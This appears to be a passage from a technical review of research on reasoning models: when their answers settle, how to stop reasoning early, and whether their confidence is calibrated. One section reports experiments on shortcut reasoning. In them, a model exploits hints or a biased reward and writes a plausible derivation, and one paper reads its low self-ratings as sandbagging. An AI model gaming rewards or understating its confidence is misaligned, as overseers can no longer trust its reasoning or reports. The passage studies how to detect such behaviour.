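Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, then used that option as the answer. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, which for a model that starts at 90% would mean a fall to about 87%. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. They summarise the savings as up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, so the figure depends on the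 threshold and on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The probe can output only four letters, so open questions would need a different readout.

### When does the answer stop changing?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

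The 32% average combines tasks with very different results. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool from a list, its answer stayed the same throughout 97.7% of traces. The figure was 58.6% for multiple-choice questions and 19.4% for mathematics problems with numeric answers. Many of the changes were brief flips that reversed within three sentences, and multiple-choice and mathematics traces had about three of these each. When Datta and colleagues counted only changes that lasted for several sentences, the answer still changed on 76.5% of the mathematics problems.

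On harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme, where accuracy was 1.5% with no reasoning. After the first step, the model could answer fewer than 4% of the questions it eventually got right, and accuracy then rose gradually with each further step.

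No single fraction of the trace is therefore a good place to cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used a probe to choose a stopping point for each question. On every dataset that differed from the probe's training data, the forced answers were more accurate than those from cutting every trace at the same fraction. The advantage was largest on AIME 2025, where traces are long.

### Wrong answers that become right

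Stopping early can also rescue a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measured both effects with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace. Retention, R, is the share of originally right answers that stay right after the cut. Correction, C, is the share of originally wrong answers that become right. If the full run has accuracy a, then

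accuracy after the cut = a · R + (1 − a) · C

When Han and colleagues kept three-quarters of the reasoning, retention was over 90%. It fell to about 75% when they kept half and just under 50% when they kept a quarter. The correction rate rose with earlier cuts, which they attribute to redundant reasoning that misleads the model.

A high correction rate can't make up for the losses if few of the original answers were wrong. In the main tests in the same paper, this model solved 92% of MATH500. At that accuracy, there would be about 460 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Cutting the reasoning in half would lose roughly 115 right answers, so accuracy could not exceed about 77% even if the cut corrected all 40 errors. Keeping only a quarter of the reasoning would limit accuracy to about 54%. Keeping three-quarters could break even only if the cut lost very few right answers or corrected most of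 the wrong ones.

Some of the corrections may also be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts will turn some wrong answers into right ones just by trying again, whether or not its reasoning is cut off. To show that the later reasoning did harm, a researcher needs to compare stopping at a given point with continuing several times from that point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) formalises this comparison. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now, and the verdict is the probability that its eventual answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict. If they are 60% and 75%, for example, stopping lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, even though some individual runs would have gone from right to wrong if they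 had continued.

According to the same paper, many plots of accuracy against reasoning length are flawed because they average over only the runs still going at each length. Runs on easy problems tend to finish early, so the remaining problems are harder on average, and accuracy can fall even if no answer gets worse. Cutting every trace at the same fractions of its length avoids this, because each point on the curve then covers the same questions.

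Forced answers may help weak models more than strong ones. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025), software periodically inserts a message stating how many tokens the model has left, then forces an answer at the deadline. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 50% to 80%, while that of QwQ-32B fell from 94% to 80%. All five models in the comparison scored between 79% and 81% with the method. This test is easier than an unexpected cutoff because a model can adjust its reasoning to the deadline. Some of the improvement may come from runs that would otherwise not have produced an answer in the required format.

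### Was the rest of the reasoning idle?

The rest of a reasoning trace may be useful even if the answer is readable after the first tenth and never changes. The model may be checking for mistakes, which is useful because nobody can be sure in advance that there are none, even though a check that finds none leaves the answer unchanged.

In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the differences between the two versions, and both it and the probe switched to another answer. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have output the Python 2 answer.

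Expressions of doubt do seem to carry information. Boppana and colleagues counted the points where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, these made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the other traces. But a trace can be placed in the first group only once its reasoning is complete, and the Python question could not have been in that group. Doubts in the text also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA.

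A second difficulty is that a probe may find an answer that the model would not yet give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues against *Reasoning Theater* that early probe confidence is not enough to show that the model has committed to an answer. In its own arithmetic experiments, the forced answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

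A probe can also detect the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* trained probes on the token just before the reasoning named a wrong candidate. On a synthetic puzzle, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on the same tokens to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Probes could easily identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it.

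This objection is weaker against the MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater*. When the same researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an attention probe that read the whole trace so far, they could decode the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues got similar results from forced answering, in which the model is prompted to give its own answer.

Forced answering has its own weakness, because the model must answer at a point its reasoning was not leading up to. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer during the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. They suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model is working out when it is cut off. If the planet trace breaks off while the model is considering Venus, for instance,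 it might answer Venus even though it would have rejected that option two sentences later.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested Qwen3 models on questions with supporting documents and replaced the correct answer in finished traces with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the documents were still in the prompt. A forced answer may therefore repeat the last conclusion in the text even when the model's internal state would support a better one.

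Forced answers can also make an answer seem settled too early. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first step t at which the forced answer F equals the correct answer a*:

c = min { t : F(question, steps 1 to t) = a* }

This definition doesn't require the answer to stay correct, so a lucky guess on a four-option question would count. If the guesses at ten successive steps were independent, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Guesses from the same trace are far from independent, but the chance of a lucky one still grows with the number of cuts. *Drop the Act* limits its claim to timing and treats as a separate question whether the written steps caused the model's answer.

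In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain and had the model rewrite everything after it. On MMLU, their measure of changed answers was 0.21, compared with 0.12 when they only cut the chain short. On ARC Easy it was 0.07, compared with 0.02. Some of these changes may come from sampling new text, but the results suggest that a faulty step can change an answer the model could have reached without its reasoning.

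The later steps can also be useful without changing the answer. Suppose a model favours Mercury after considering two planets, then rules out Venus. Its forced answer is still Mercury, but it has better grounds for that answer, so its confidence should rise if it is well calibrated.

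## Does confidence during reasoning match the chance of being right?

A researcher who cuts a trace after the model has ruled out Venus can check for the expected rise in confidence in four ways. They can measure the probability of the forced answer, sample several continuations from the cut and see how often they agree, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or use a probe to estimate confidence from the activations. Only the probe can be trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The probability and the agreement measure how far the model has settled on an answer, and the stated number is generated text, so whether any of them matches the chance of being right has to be tested by experiment.

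### Getting a number at the cut

For a one-letter answer, the probability of the forced answer comes straight from the softmax. Longer answers need a rule for combining token probabilities. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose a model writes 115 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99. The average is 0.85, but the probability of writing the whole number is the product, 0.56. The average tends to be high for long answers because later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones. It may still rank answers well, but it isn't the probability of any event.

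Repeated sampling avoids this problem by counting whole answers. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, cut each trace at several points, added a sentence announcing the final answer, and sampled eight continuations from each cut. They summarised the results as answer entropy:

H = −Σₐ p̂(a) · log₂ p̂(a)

Here p̂(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a. If six of the eight say Mercury and two say Venus, then

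H = −0.75 · log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 · log₂ 0.25 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

Entropy ranges from 0 bits when all eight answers are identical to 3 bits when all eight differ. A simpler measure is the share of the most common answer, which is 75% here. That share would stay at 75% if the other two continuations named two different planets, but the entropy would rise to 1.06 bits. Neither measure depends on which answer is correct, so six votes for Venus and two for Mercury would score the same as the original split.

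Eight is also a small number of samples. If the model has a 90% chance of saying Mercury, all eight samples will say Mercury 43% of the time, and the estimated entropy will be zero even though the model has a 10% chance of answering differently.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6, even though agreement was falling steadily. An agreement of 60% therefore means little unless we know the temperature and have checked agreement against accuracy on questions with known answers.

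*When Confidence Rises Too Early* computes entropy from a single run, using the model's probabilities for the first token of the forced answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method took 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem, compared with 3.82 seconds for one that samples repeatedly. However, the first token may not distinguish between candidate answers. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, the entropy would be near zero even if the model were split evenly between 115 and 105, because both start with 1.

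Asking the model to state its confidence as a number also takes little compute, but *When Confidence Rises Too Early* prompts the model for confidence in its eventual answer, not in the answer it would give if stopped at that point.

A probe can use activations the model has already computed, so it can give an estimate at any token. But it needs labelled traces for training, and Sarfati's group used 11,835 of them to train each probe in one experiment.

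### High confidence in wrong answers

Feng and colleagues measured answer entropy in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems at six levels of difficulty. Entropy fell as the models reasoned, following very similar curves for both models at all six levels. It ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers therefore left entropy out of their search for features that mark good reasoning.

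*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports much the same for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, on mathematics problems with pictures. It measures how much the first t tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the answer the model eventually gives:

gain(t) = P(final answer | question, first t tokens) − P(final answer | question)

The gain grew at a similar rate in traces that ended in right and wrong answers. Part of this rise follows from the design, because the experiment tracks whichever answer the model ended up with. If a model starts with even odds on Mercury and Venus and ends almost certain of one, the probability of its final answer rises from 50% to nearly 100%, however good or bad its reasons. The closeness of the two curves is more informative, because it means their shape gave almost no indication of which answers were right.

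A well-calibrated model can still be highly confident in some wrong answers. If it ended every trace at 90% confidence, it would be right nine times out of ten, and its wrong answers would end at 90% too. But a model that is usually wrong can't be calibrated if it is highly confident in most of its errors. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, where they asked a model factual questions and had it state its confidence after reasoning. It answered only 34.5% correctly, with an ECE of 0.383, and stated a confidence above 70% in 88.6% of its errors. Training the model on its stated confidence reduced the ECE to 0.049, so at least part of the failure was in how the model reported its confidence.

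Low entropy at the end of reasoning may be justified on easy problems, where most answers are right, but probably isn't on hard ones. Entropy fell along similar curves at every difficulty level, while accuracy was presumably lower on the harder problems.

### What a probe can predict before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues used open-ended forecasting questions, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The prompt usually included several news articles. They ran the 8-billion-parameter forecaster ten times on each of 302 test questions. They trained probes on other questions to predict whether the forecaster's final answer would be right. The probes covered all 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning trace.

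Probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. At that point the model's state is the same for all ten runs of a question, so the probe can rank questions but can't predict which runs of a question will succeed. Ranking questions alone can produce a respectable AUROC. The readout in an earlier example, which gave 90% to half of its answers and 40% to the other half, scored 0.77 without separating right from wrong within either half.

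Such a probe could detect, for example, whether an article names the answer. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions where an article did, and on about 30% of the others. Few prompts contained the answer, so detecting it is unlikely to account for the whole score.

The probe chosen for the main comparison reads layer 21 late in the reasoning. It separated right from wrong answers no better than the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, less than half the 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

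Attention probes, the kind used in *Reasoning Theater*, ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which summarise how activation features vary together across tokens, ranked answers about as well and were far better calibrated. The comparison used raw probabilities, so recalibrating them could probably remove much of the attention probes' calibration error.

The covariance probe's calibration carried over only partly to new material. On a separate set of questions from Al Jazeera, its ECE rose to 0.140. Stated confidence did worse, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.587, not far above chance.

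They then tested forced answering on a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, giving it an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once. The forced answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two other sets. Stated confidence hardly depended on the reasoning. Average confidence on each question with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average without it, and confidence did not generally shift up or down.

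Reasoning increased the probability of the leading candidate answer for about two-thirds of the questions, while the confidence the model stated stayed about the same. Whether this model became more confident as it reasoned therefore depends on how confidence is measured. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Among questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected 4% and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer in 72%. The rest presumably went from one wrong answer to another.

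Sarfati and colleagues also computed the entropy of the eight most probable forced answers and split the test questions into thirds.

| Entropy before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

Here, low entropy before the model had written any reasoning meant the answer was more likely to be correct. But even in the third with the lowest entropy, where one candidate had most of the probability, the answer was wrong almost half the time.

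Forecasting may be an extreme case, because reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from both the articles and the model. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates. In mathematics, a model can often work out what it doesn't already know. On competition problems, a probe that read Qwen3-8B's state just before its final answer had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for confidence based on token probabilities. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the forecasting result, but the probe's higher AUROC would be expected if a finished calculation provides better evidence of whether it succeeded than a forecast does.

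### Is early confidence a good sign?

Hosseini and colleagues treat early high confidence as a sign that the answer will be right. They made the model answer each time its reasoning reached the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking something. The tests included 60 AIME problems with 15 reasoning traces each, easier mathematics problems, and graduate-level science questions. Confidence typically rose quickly and stayed high in traces that ended in a right answer, but tended to fluctuate in those that ended in a wrong one. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, right traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000.

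Early confidence separated right traces from wrong ones better than late confidence did, because confidence eventually rose in the wrong traces too. This agrees with the low final entropy that Feng's group found. But the late overlap may be partly a selection effect, as in plots of accuracy against reasoning length, because the right traces still running at late steps probably come from harder problems.

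Problem difficulty could also explain some of the early separation. A model is likely to be both confident and right on an easy problem, and neither on a hard one, so early confidence may identify easy problems more than good traces. Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty in their study of trace length by comparing 16 traces of the same question, and shorter traces were still more accurate for most of the ten models they tested. The same comparison for early confidence would show whether it distinguishes correct from incorrect traces of the same question.

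Trace length is also a strong baseline for predicting correctness. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) estimates the chance of eventual success from the reasoning so far. Some of its signals helped rank long traces, but on AIME they did not beat baselines that took length into account. Filtering simple confidence scores over time often improved the probability estimates without improving AUROC.

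A model's confidence can be unstable even when it has found the answer. In one trace from Hosseini and colleagues, a model had to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. It reached the correct answer, 5694, then went back over the same digits more than 200 times until it hit its limit of 32,768 tokens.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* treats the same early rise as a warning. It looks for shortcut reasoning, in which a model takes its answer from a hint or a loophole and then writes a plausible derivation. The experiments created shortcuts in three ways:

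- An open hint told the model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value.
- A hidden hint used the correct answer as the question's index number, and the model learned to exploit this during training.
- A biased reward accepted any answer divisible by 5, whether or not it was correct.

For the two kinds of hint, a trace counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the biased reward, a trace counted if its answer passed the biased check but failed a proper one. The researchers measured confidence after each step and computed the area under the confidence curve, which is large when confidence is high from the start. Shortcut traces tended to have larger areas. The table gives the AUROC for telling shortcut traces from faithful ones when a 3-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems.

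| Measure of confidence | Open hint | Hidden hint | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight samples | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Stated number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Choice between "will pass" and "won't pass" | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |

What the likelihood measure tracks helps explain the 0.100. It tracks the correct answer, so a model scores low when it exploits the biased reward and works toward a wrong one. In one example, the model had correctly worked out two terms, 1 and 15, and only had to add them to finish the problem, but it answered 15, which is divisible by 5, instead of 16.

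Asking the model directly worked badly. In most settings, the model rated shortcut traces lower than faithful ones. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* interprets this as sandbagging, meaning that the model deliberately understates its confidence. A simpler possibility is that reasoning built around a borrowed answer really is weaker. The model was prompted to judge the written reasoning, so a low rating would then be fair even though the model's answer was already fixed.

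The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they use early confidence to predict different things. Hosseini and colleagues compare correct answers with wrong ones. In both hint experiments, the shortcut answers and the faithful answers are all correct, and they differ in how the model reached them. Someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer could still treat early confidence as a good sign in those experiments, as long as the hint is correct. With the biased reward, early confidence went with wrong answers, so it would mislead that person too.

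The tasks explain much of what remains. AIME and the other standard tests contain no planted hints, so early confidence usually means that the model finds the problem easy, though it might also mean that the model has seen the problem before. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training included many of the competition problems they used, because oddities in its results on those problems disappeared on newer tests. A model that remembered an answer would be confident early and correct without much reasoning. This would look like success on a benchmark but would not carry over to new problems.

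### New evidence or commitment

A model that reasons without tools gets no new information from outside, but it can still produce something that works like evidence, such as a calculation result it could not have predicted at the start. If that result supports its current answer, higher confidence is justified. Confidence could also rise simply because the text so far favours an answer and each new sentence builds on it.

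He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a way to tell these apart without an answer key. If a reasoner responds only to evidence, nobody should be able to predict from its current belief which way the belief will move next. Someone who is 80% sure and expects to be 90% sure after more thought should be 90% sure already. In symbols, if b is the starting belief and Δb the change during reasoning,

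E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

To test this, they fit a straight line to the changes:

Δb = β₀ + M · b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. If M is 0.1 and the line crosses zero at 50%, a starting belief of 80% will rise by 3 percentage points on average, and one of 20% will fall by 3.

He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models and prompts in forecasting, in debates about values, and in predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. They call this belief entrenchment. On questions with known answers, a higher score went with worse Brier scores. Another language model rated the beliefs from the written reasoning, so the results describe what the text expresses, which may differ from the model's internal state. Random errors in those ratings can't easily explain the positive slopes, because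 rating a starting belief too high tends to make the later change look too low, which pushes the slope down.

A positive slope could also come from excessive caution at the start. Suppose a model begins at 60% confidence on a group of questions and its answers are right 80% of the time. Moving to 80% would be predictable and would also improve its calibration. The slope alone therefore can't show that a particular rise is unjustified, although the link with worse Brier scores suggests that initial caution is not the main explanation.

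Direct edits to the reasoning give firmer evidence that earlier text can make a model persist in a mistake. Feng and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and removed branches that the models had tried and abandoned. Accuracy rose substantially when the models continued from the edited traces, so the abandoned branches had evidently kept influencing the later reasoning.

There is little support so far for the stronger claim that more reasoning eventually makes calibration worse. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a theory in which a language model picks a hypothesis at the start and grows more confident as it writes text consistent with it, while its accuracy stays the same. But they tested only one language model at several lengths of reasoning, on 47 trick questions, and its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning.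 The theory predicts the opposite for long traces.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence when its answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong. After training with the method in *CALIBER*, one model's average confidence on mathematics problems rose from 78.5% before reasoning to 83.5% afterwards when its answer was right, and fell from 62.6% to 54.5% when it was wrong.

The most direct test is to compare the rise in confidence with the rise in accuracy over many questions. Suppose average confidence in the forced answer rises from 50% to 80%. If accuracy rises from 50% to 78%, the added confidence mostly reflects new evidence, but if accuracy reaches only 52%, it mostly reflects commitment to an answer. The forecasting result looks like commitment, since reasoning usually strengthened the leading answer but added only 1.9 points of accuracy. In hard mathematics, forced answers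 become much more accurate during the trace, so at least part of the rise in confidence must reflect real progress. This comparison isn't possible for a single trace, where a rise in confidence shows only that the model has narrowed its range of answers.

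## Can a model be trained to stop early, and can a rule decide when?

Most of the models in the experiments so far learned only from their final outputs, which helps explain why their partial answers often came with unreliable confidence. Developers can train the model on its partial answers too, or leave it unchanged and add a rule that stops the computation once some score passes a threshold. Training mostly makes early answers more accurate, and stopping rules mostly limit the accuracy lost by stopping early, so neither automatically produces calibrated confidence.

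### Training the intermediate layers

The most direct method gives every layer its own share of the training loss. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, did this with a version of T5, a Google model that has one stack of layers for reading the input and another, here with eight layers, for writing the output. If Lᵢ is the loss when layer i of the writing stack predicts the next token, they minimised

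L = Σᵢ ωᵢ · Lᵢ, where ωᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + 8)

Layer 8 has a weight of 8/36 (22%), and layer 1 has a weight of 1/36 (3%). Favouring the upper layers mostly preserved the full model's performance. Each Lᵢ is the same kind of loss that pushes a final output towards calibration, so it should push the earlier predictions that way too. But the main experiments measured speed and text quality, which don't show whether the early probabilities were calibrated.

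This method changes the whole model. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, Valade (2024) instead froze existing Pythia models and added four exit heads (extra output steps) at about one, two, three and four fifths of the depth. Valade trained each head to reproduce the final output's probabilities, so, as with the tuned lens, a head that copies the full model's mistakes gets a perfect score.

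Heads that began as copies of the model's output step had a lower loss at first than heads that began with random weights, but they tended to be overconfident even when wrong. The heads with random starting weights soon reached a lower loss and spread their probabilities more widely when uncertain. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that the ordinary output step is overconfident when applied a few layers too early.

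Looped models apply the same principle to repeated passes through a block. This training probably explains why Ouro can stop after two or three passes, while Nanbeige-4.2-3B can't stop after one. But accuracy after each pass doesn't show whether confidence is calibrated. For Ouro to be calibrated after every pass, its average confidence on MMLU would have to rise with its accuracy, from about 41% after one pass to 67% after four.

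### Rewarding answers from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that finds the answer after 2,000 tokens earns no more than one that takes 8,000. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed this with a method called AnytimeReasoner. It cuts each trace at several token budgets, makes the model answer at every cut, and rewards each right answer:

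reward = Σⱼ Pⱼ · r(answer after bⱼ tokens)

Here bⱼ is a budget, Pⱼ is its weight, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the budgets are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, with equal weights. A trace whose answer becomes right at 4,000 tokens and stays right scores 0.75, while one whose answer becomes right only at 8,000 scores 0.25.

The cuts also help locate the useful part of a trace. The method compares the rewards still to come with those earned at earlier cuts, so tokens written after the answer is right get less credit than the ones that led to it. The method also trains the model to answer from incomplete reasoning, which ordinary training rarely does.

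Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 cuts | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
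| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded equally at four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The full method beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average across the cuts, but a version with no reward for early reasoning already gained 1.9 points. That version still trained the model to answer at all four budgets and used a less noisy estimate of each token's contribution. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better training in general and better use of unfinished reasoning, and less of it from reaching the answer sooner. Adding the reward changed accuracy at full length by only 0.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over the cuts improved by up to 5 points, though accuracy at full length fluctuated during training.

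The first column of the table is a plain average, so it falls if a model's answers get worse as it continues. The Anytime Index, which Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, propose as a measure of the same ability, doesn't always have this property. It is the area under a curve of quality against tokens:

index = Σₜ ½(Q*ₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / [(b_T − b₁) · Q_max]

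The sum runs over neighbouring budgets, from b₁ to b_T, and Q_max is the upper limit of the score. Q*ₜ is the best score at any budget up to bₜ, so the curve never goes down. Suppose one model scores 20%, 40% and 60% at three evenly spaced budgets, and another scores 60%, 40% and 20%. With an upper limit of 100%, the improving model has an index of 0.40 and the deteriorating one has 0.60. Without the running maximum, both would have 0.40.

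On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B had an index of 58.2% with ordinary prompting, but its average accuracy over the budgets was 43.5%, and at the last budget, 1,600 tokens, its accuracy was 28.4%. A user who interrupted the model at that point would get answers little better than guesses. The running maximum would be reasonable for a system that could return its best earlier answer, but the system would have to recognise that answer, which is the problem confidence is supposed to solve.

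Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve early answers without training. They put pairs of better and worse partial reasoning into the prompt, each pair cut to the same length. The index, averaged over three tests, rose for all seven models, by 1.1 to 11.1 points. The largest increase, for GPT-OSS-120B, came mainly from trip planning, where its index rose from 45.9% to 78.3%. Its index on AIME fell slightly.

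### Training confidence before and after reasoning

AnytimeReasoner rewards correct answers without considering confidence, and this kind of training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, no better than chance. On GPQA, its ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609. Rewarding truncated answers might affect confidence differently, but nothing in AnytimeReasoner's reward would prevent a similar loss of reliability.

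CALIBER, from the same paper, also rewards the confidence that the model states before reasoning and after answering. Leaving out a term for following the required format, its reward is

reward = c + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

Here c is 1 if this attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the share of right answers among 32 attempts at the same problem. The reward uses the squared error from the Brier score, so the average reward is highest when each confidence equals the true probability. The term c is necessary because without it a model could get a high reward by giving wrong answers with confidence near zero.

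On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained only one confidence and 0.211 for the correctness-only reward. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one percentage point below the correctness-only version. Finlay and colleagues used these same questions to choose which training checkpoint to report, so other subjects are a fairer test. The ECE was 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the model answered only 5% correctly. CALIBER still beat every single-confidence method on all three.

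Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, training the earlier confidence on c and the later one on s. The 7-billion-parameter model did about as well on mathematics as before, but on the other three subjects the swap raised ECE in both the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models. This supports giving each confidence a target suited to the information available at that point.

All these ECE figures are for confidence after reasoning. The larger model's confidence before reasoning is much less reliable. On mathematics, it averaged 93.6% when the eventual answer was right and 91.2% when it was wrong. On SimpleQA, it averaged about 88% whether the answer was right or wrong, although the model's accuracy was below 5%. Using this confidence to decide whether to run the reasoning would be badly misleading.

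GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. The target s is identical for all of them, so if the model states nearly the same early confidence every time, GRPO has little to reinforce. To address this, Finlay and colleagues first trained the early confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model but only 100 in the larger one. The shorter warm-up may have contributed to the larger model's weak early confidence.

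CALIBER also gives no confidence estimates between the start and end of the reasoning. Adding a squared-error term at each of AnytimeReasoner's cuts could train the model to give both an answer and a calibrated confidence at 2,000 tokens, 4,000 tokens and so on. Neither paper tests this combination, which would be the most direct attempt to train calibrated partial answers.

### Two calibrated checkpoints, one overconfident rule

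Even if training made every checkpoint calibrated, a rule for choosing between them could be overconfident. Suppose the model has two checkpoints, and the rule stops at the first one where confidence reaches 90%. At each checkpoint, 100 answers have 90% confidence and 90 of them are right. Eighty questions are in this group at both checkpoints, and the model answers them all correctly. The other 20 answers at each checkpoint include 10 right ones, so the rule stops on 120 questions with 90% confidence, but only 100 of the answers (83%) are right.

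| Where confidence reaches 90% | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | 80 | 80 |
| First checkpoint only | 20 | 10 |
| Second checkpoint only | 20 | 10 |

The rule stops on 120 questions and gets 100 of them right, so its 90% answers are only 83% accurate. The second checkpoint looks calibrated because of the 80 easy questions, but the rule has already stopped on those. It stops on 20 questions at the second checkpoint and gets only 10 right. Additional checkpoints lower the accuracy further. If each one added 20 questions with 10 right answers, four checkpoints in total would give 120 right answers out of 160, or 75%.

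An engineer can avoid this by measuring accuracy at the second checkpoint only on questions that reach it. Valade's procedure instead calibrates each exit head on every token in the calibration data, including those on which an earlier head would have stopped. It finds the lowest score above which the head agrees with the full model at least a chosen share of the time, say 90%. Valade presents this rate as a minimum for the predictions that pass the threshold in use, but as in the example, the real rate could be lower once several heads act in sequence.

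An average over all answers above a threshold can also hide poor answers close to it. If 80 answers agree with the full model 99% of the time and 20 borderline ones agree 60% of the time, the group averages 91% and passes a 90% test. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter criterion. It estimates the chance of agreement at each confidence level, then sets the threshold where that chance reaches the target. If the estimate is accurate, the borderline answers should then meet the target too.

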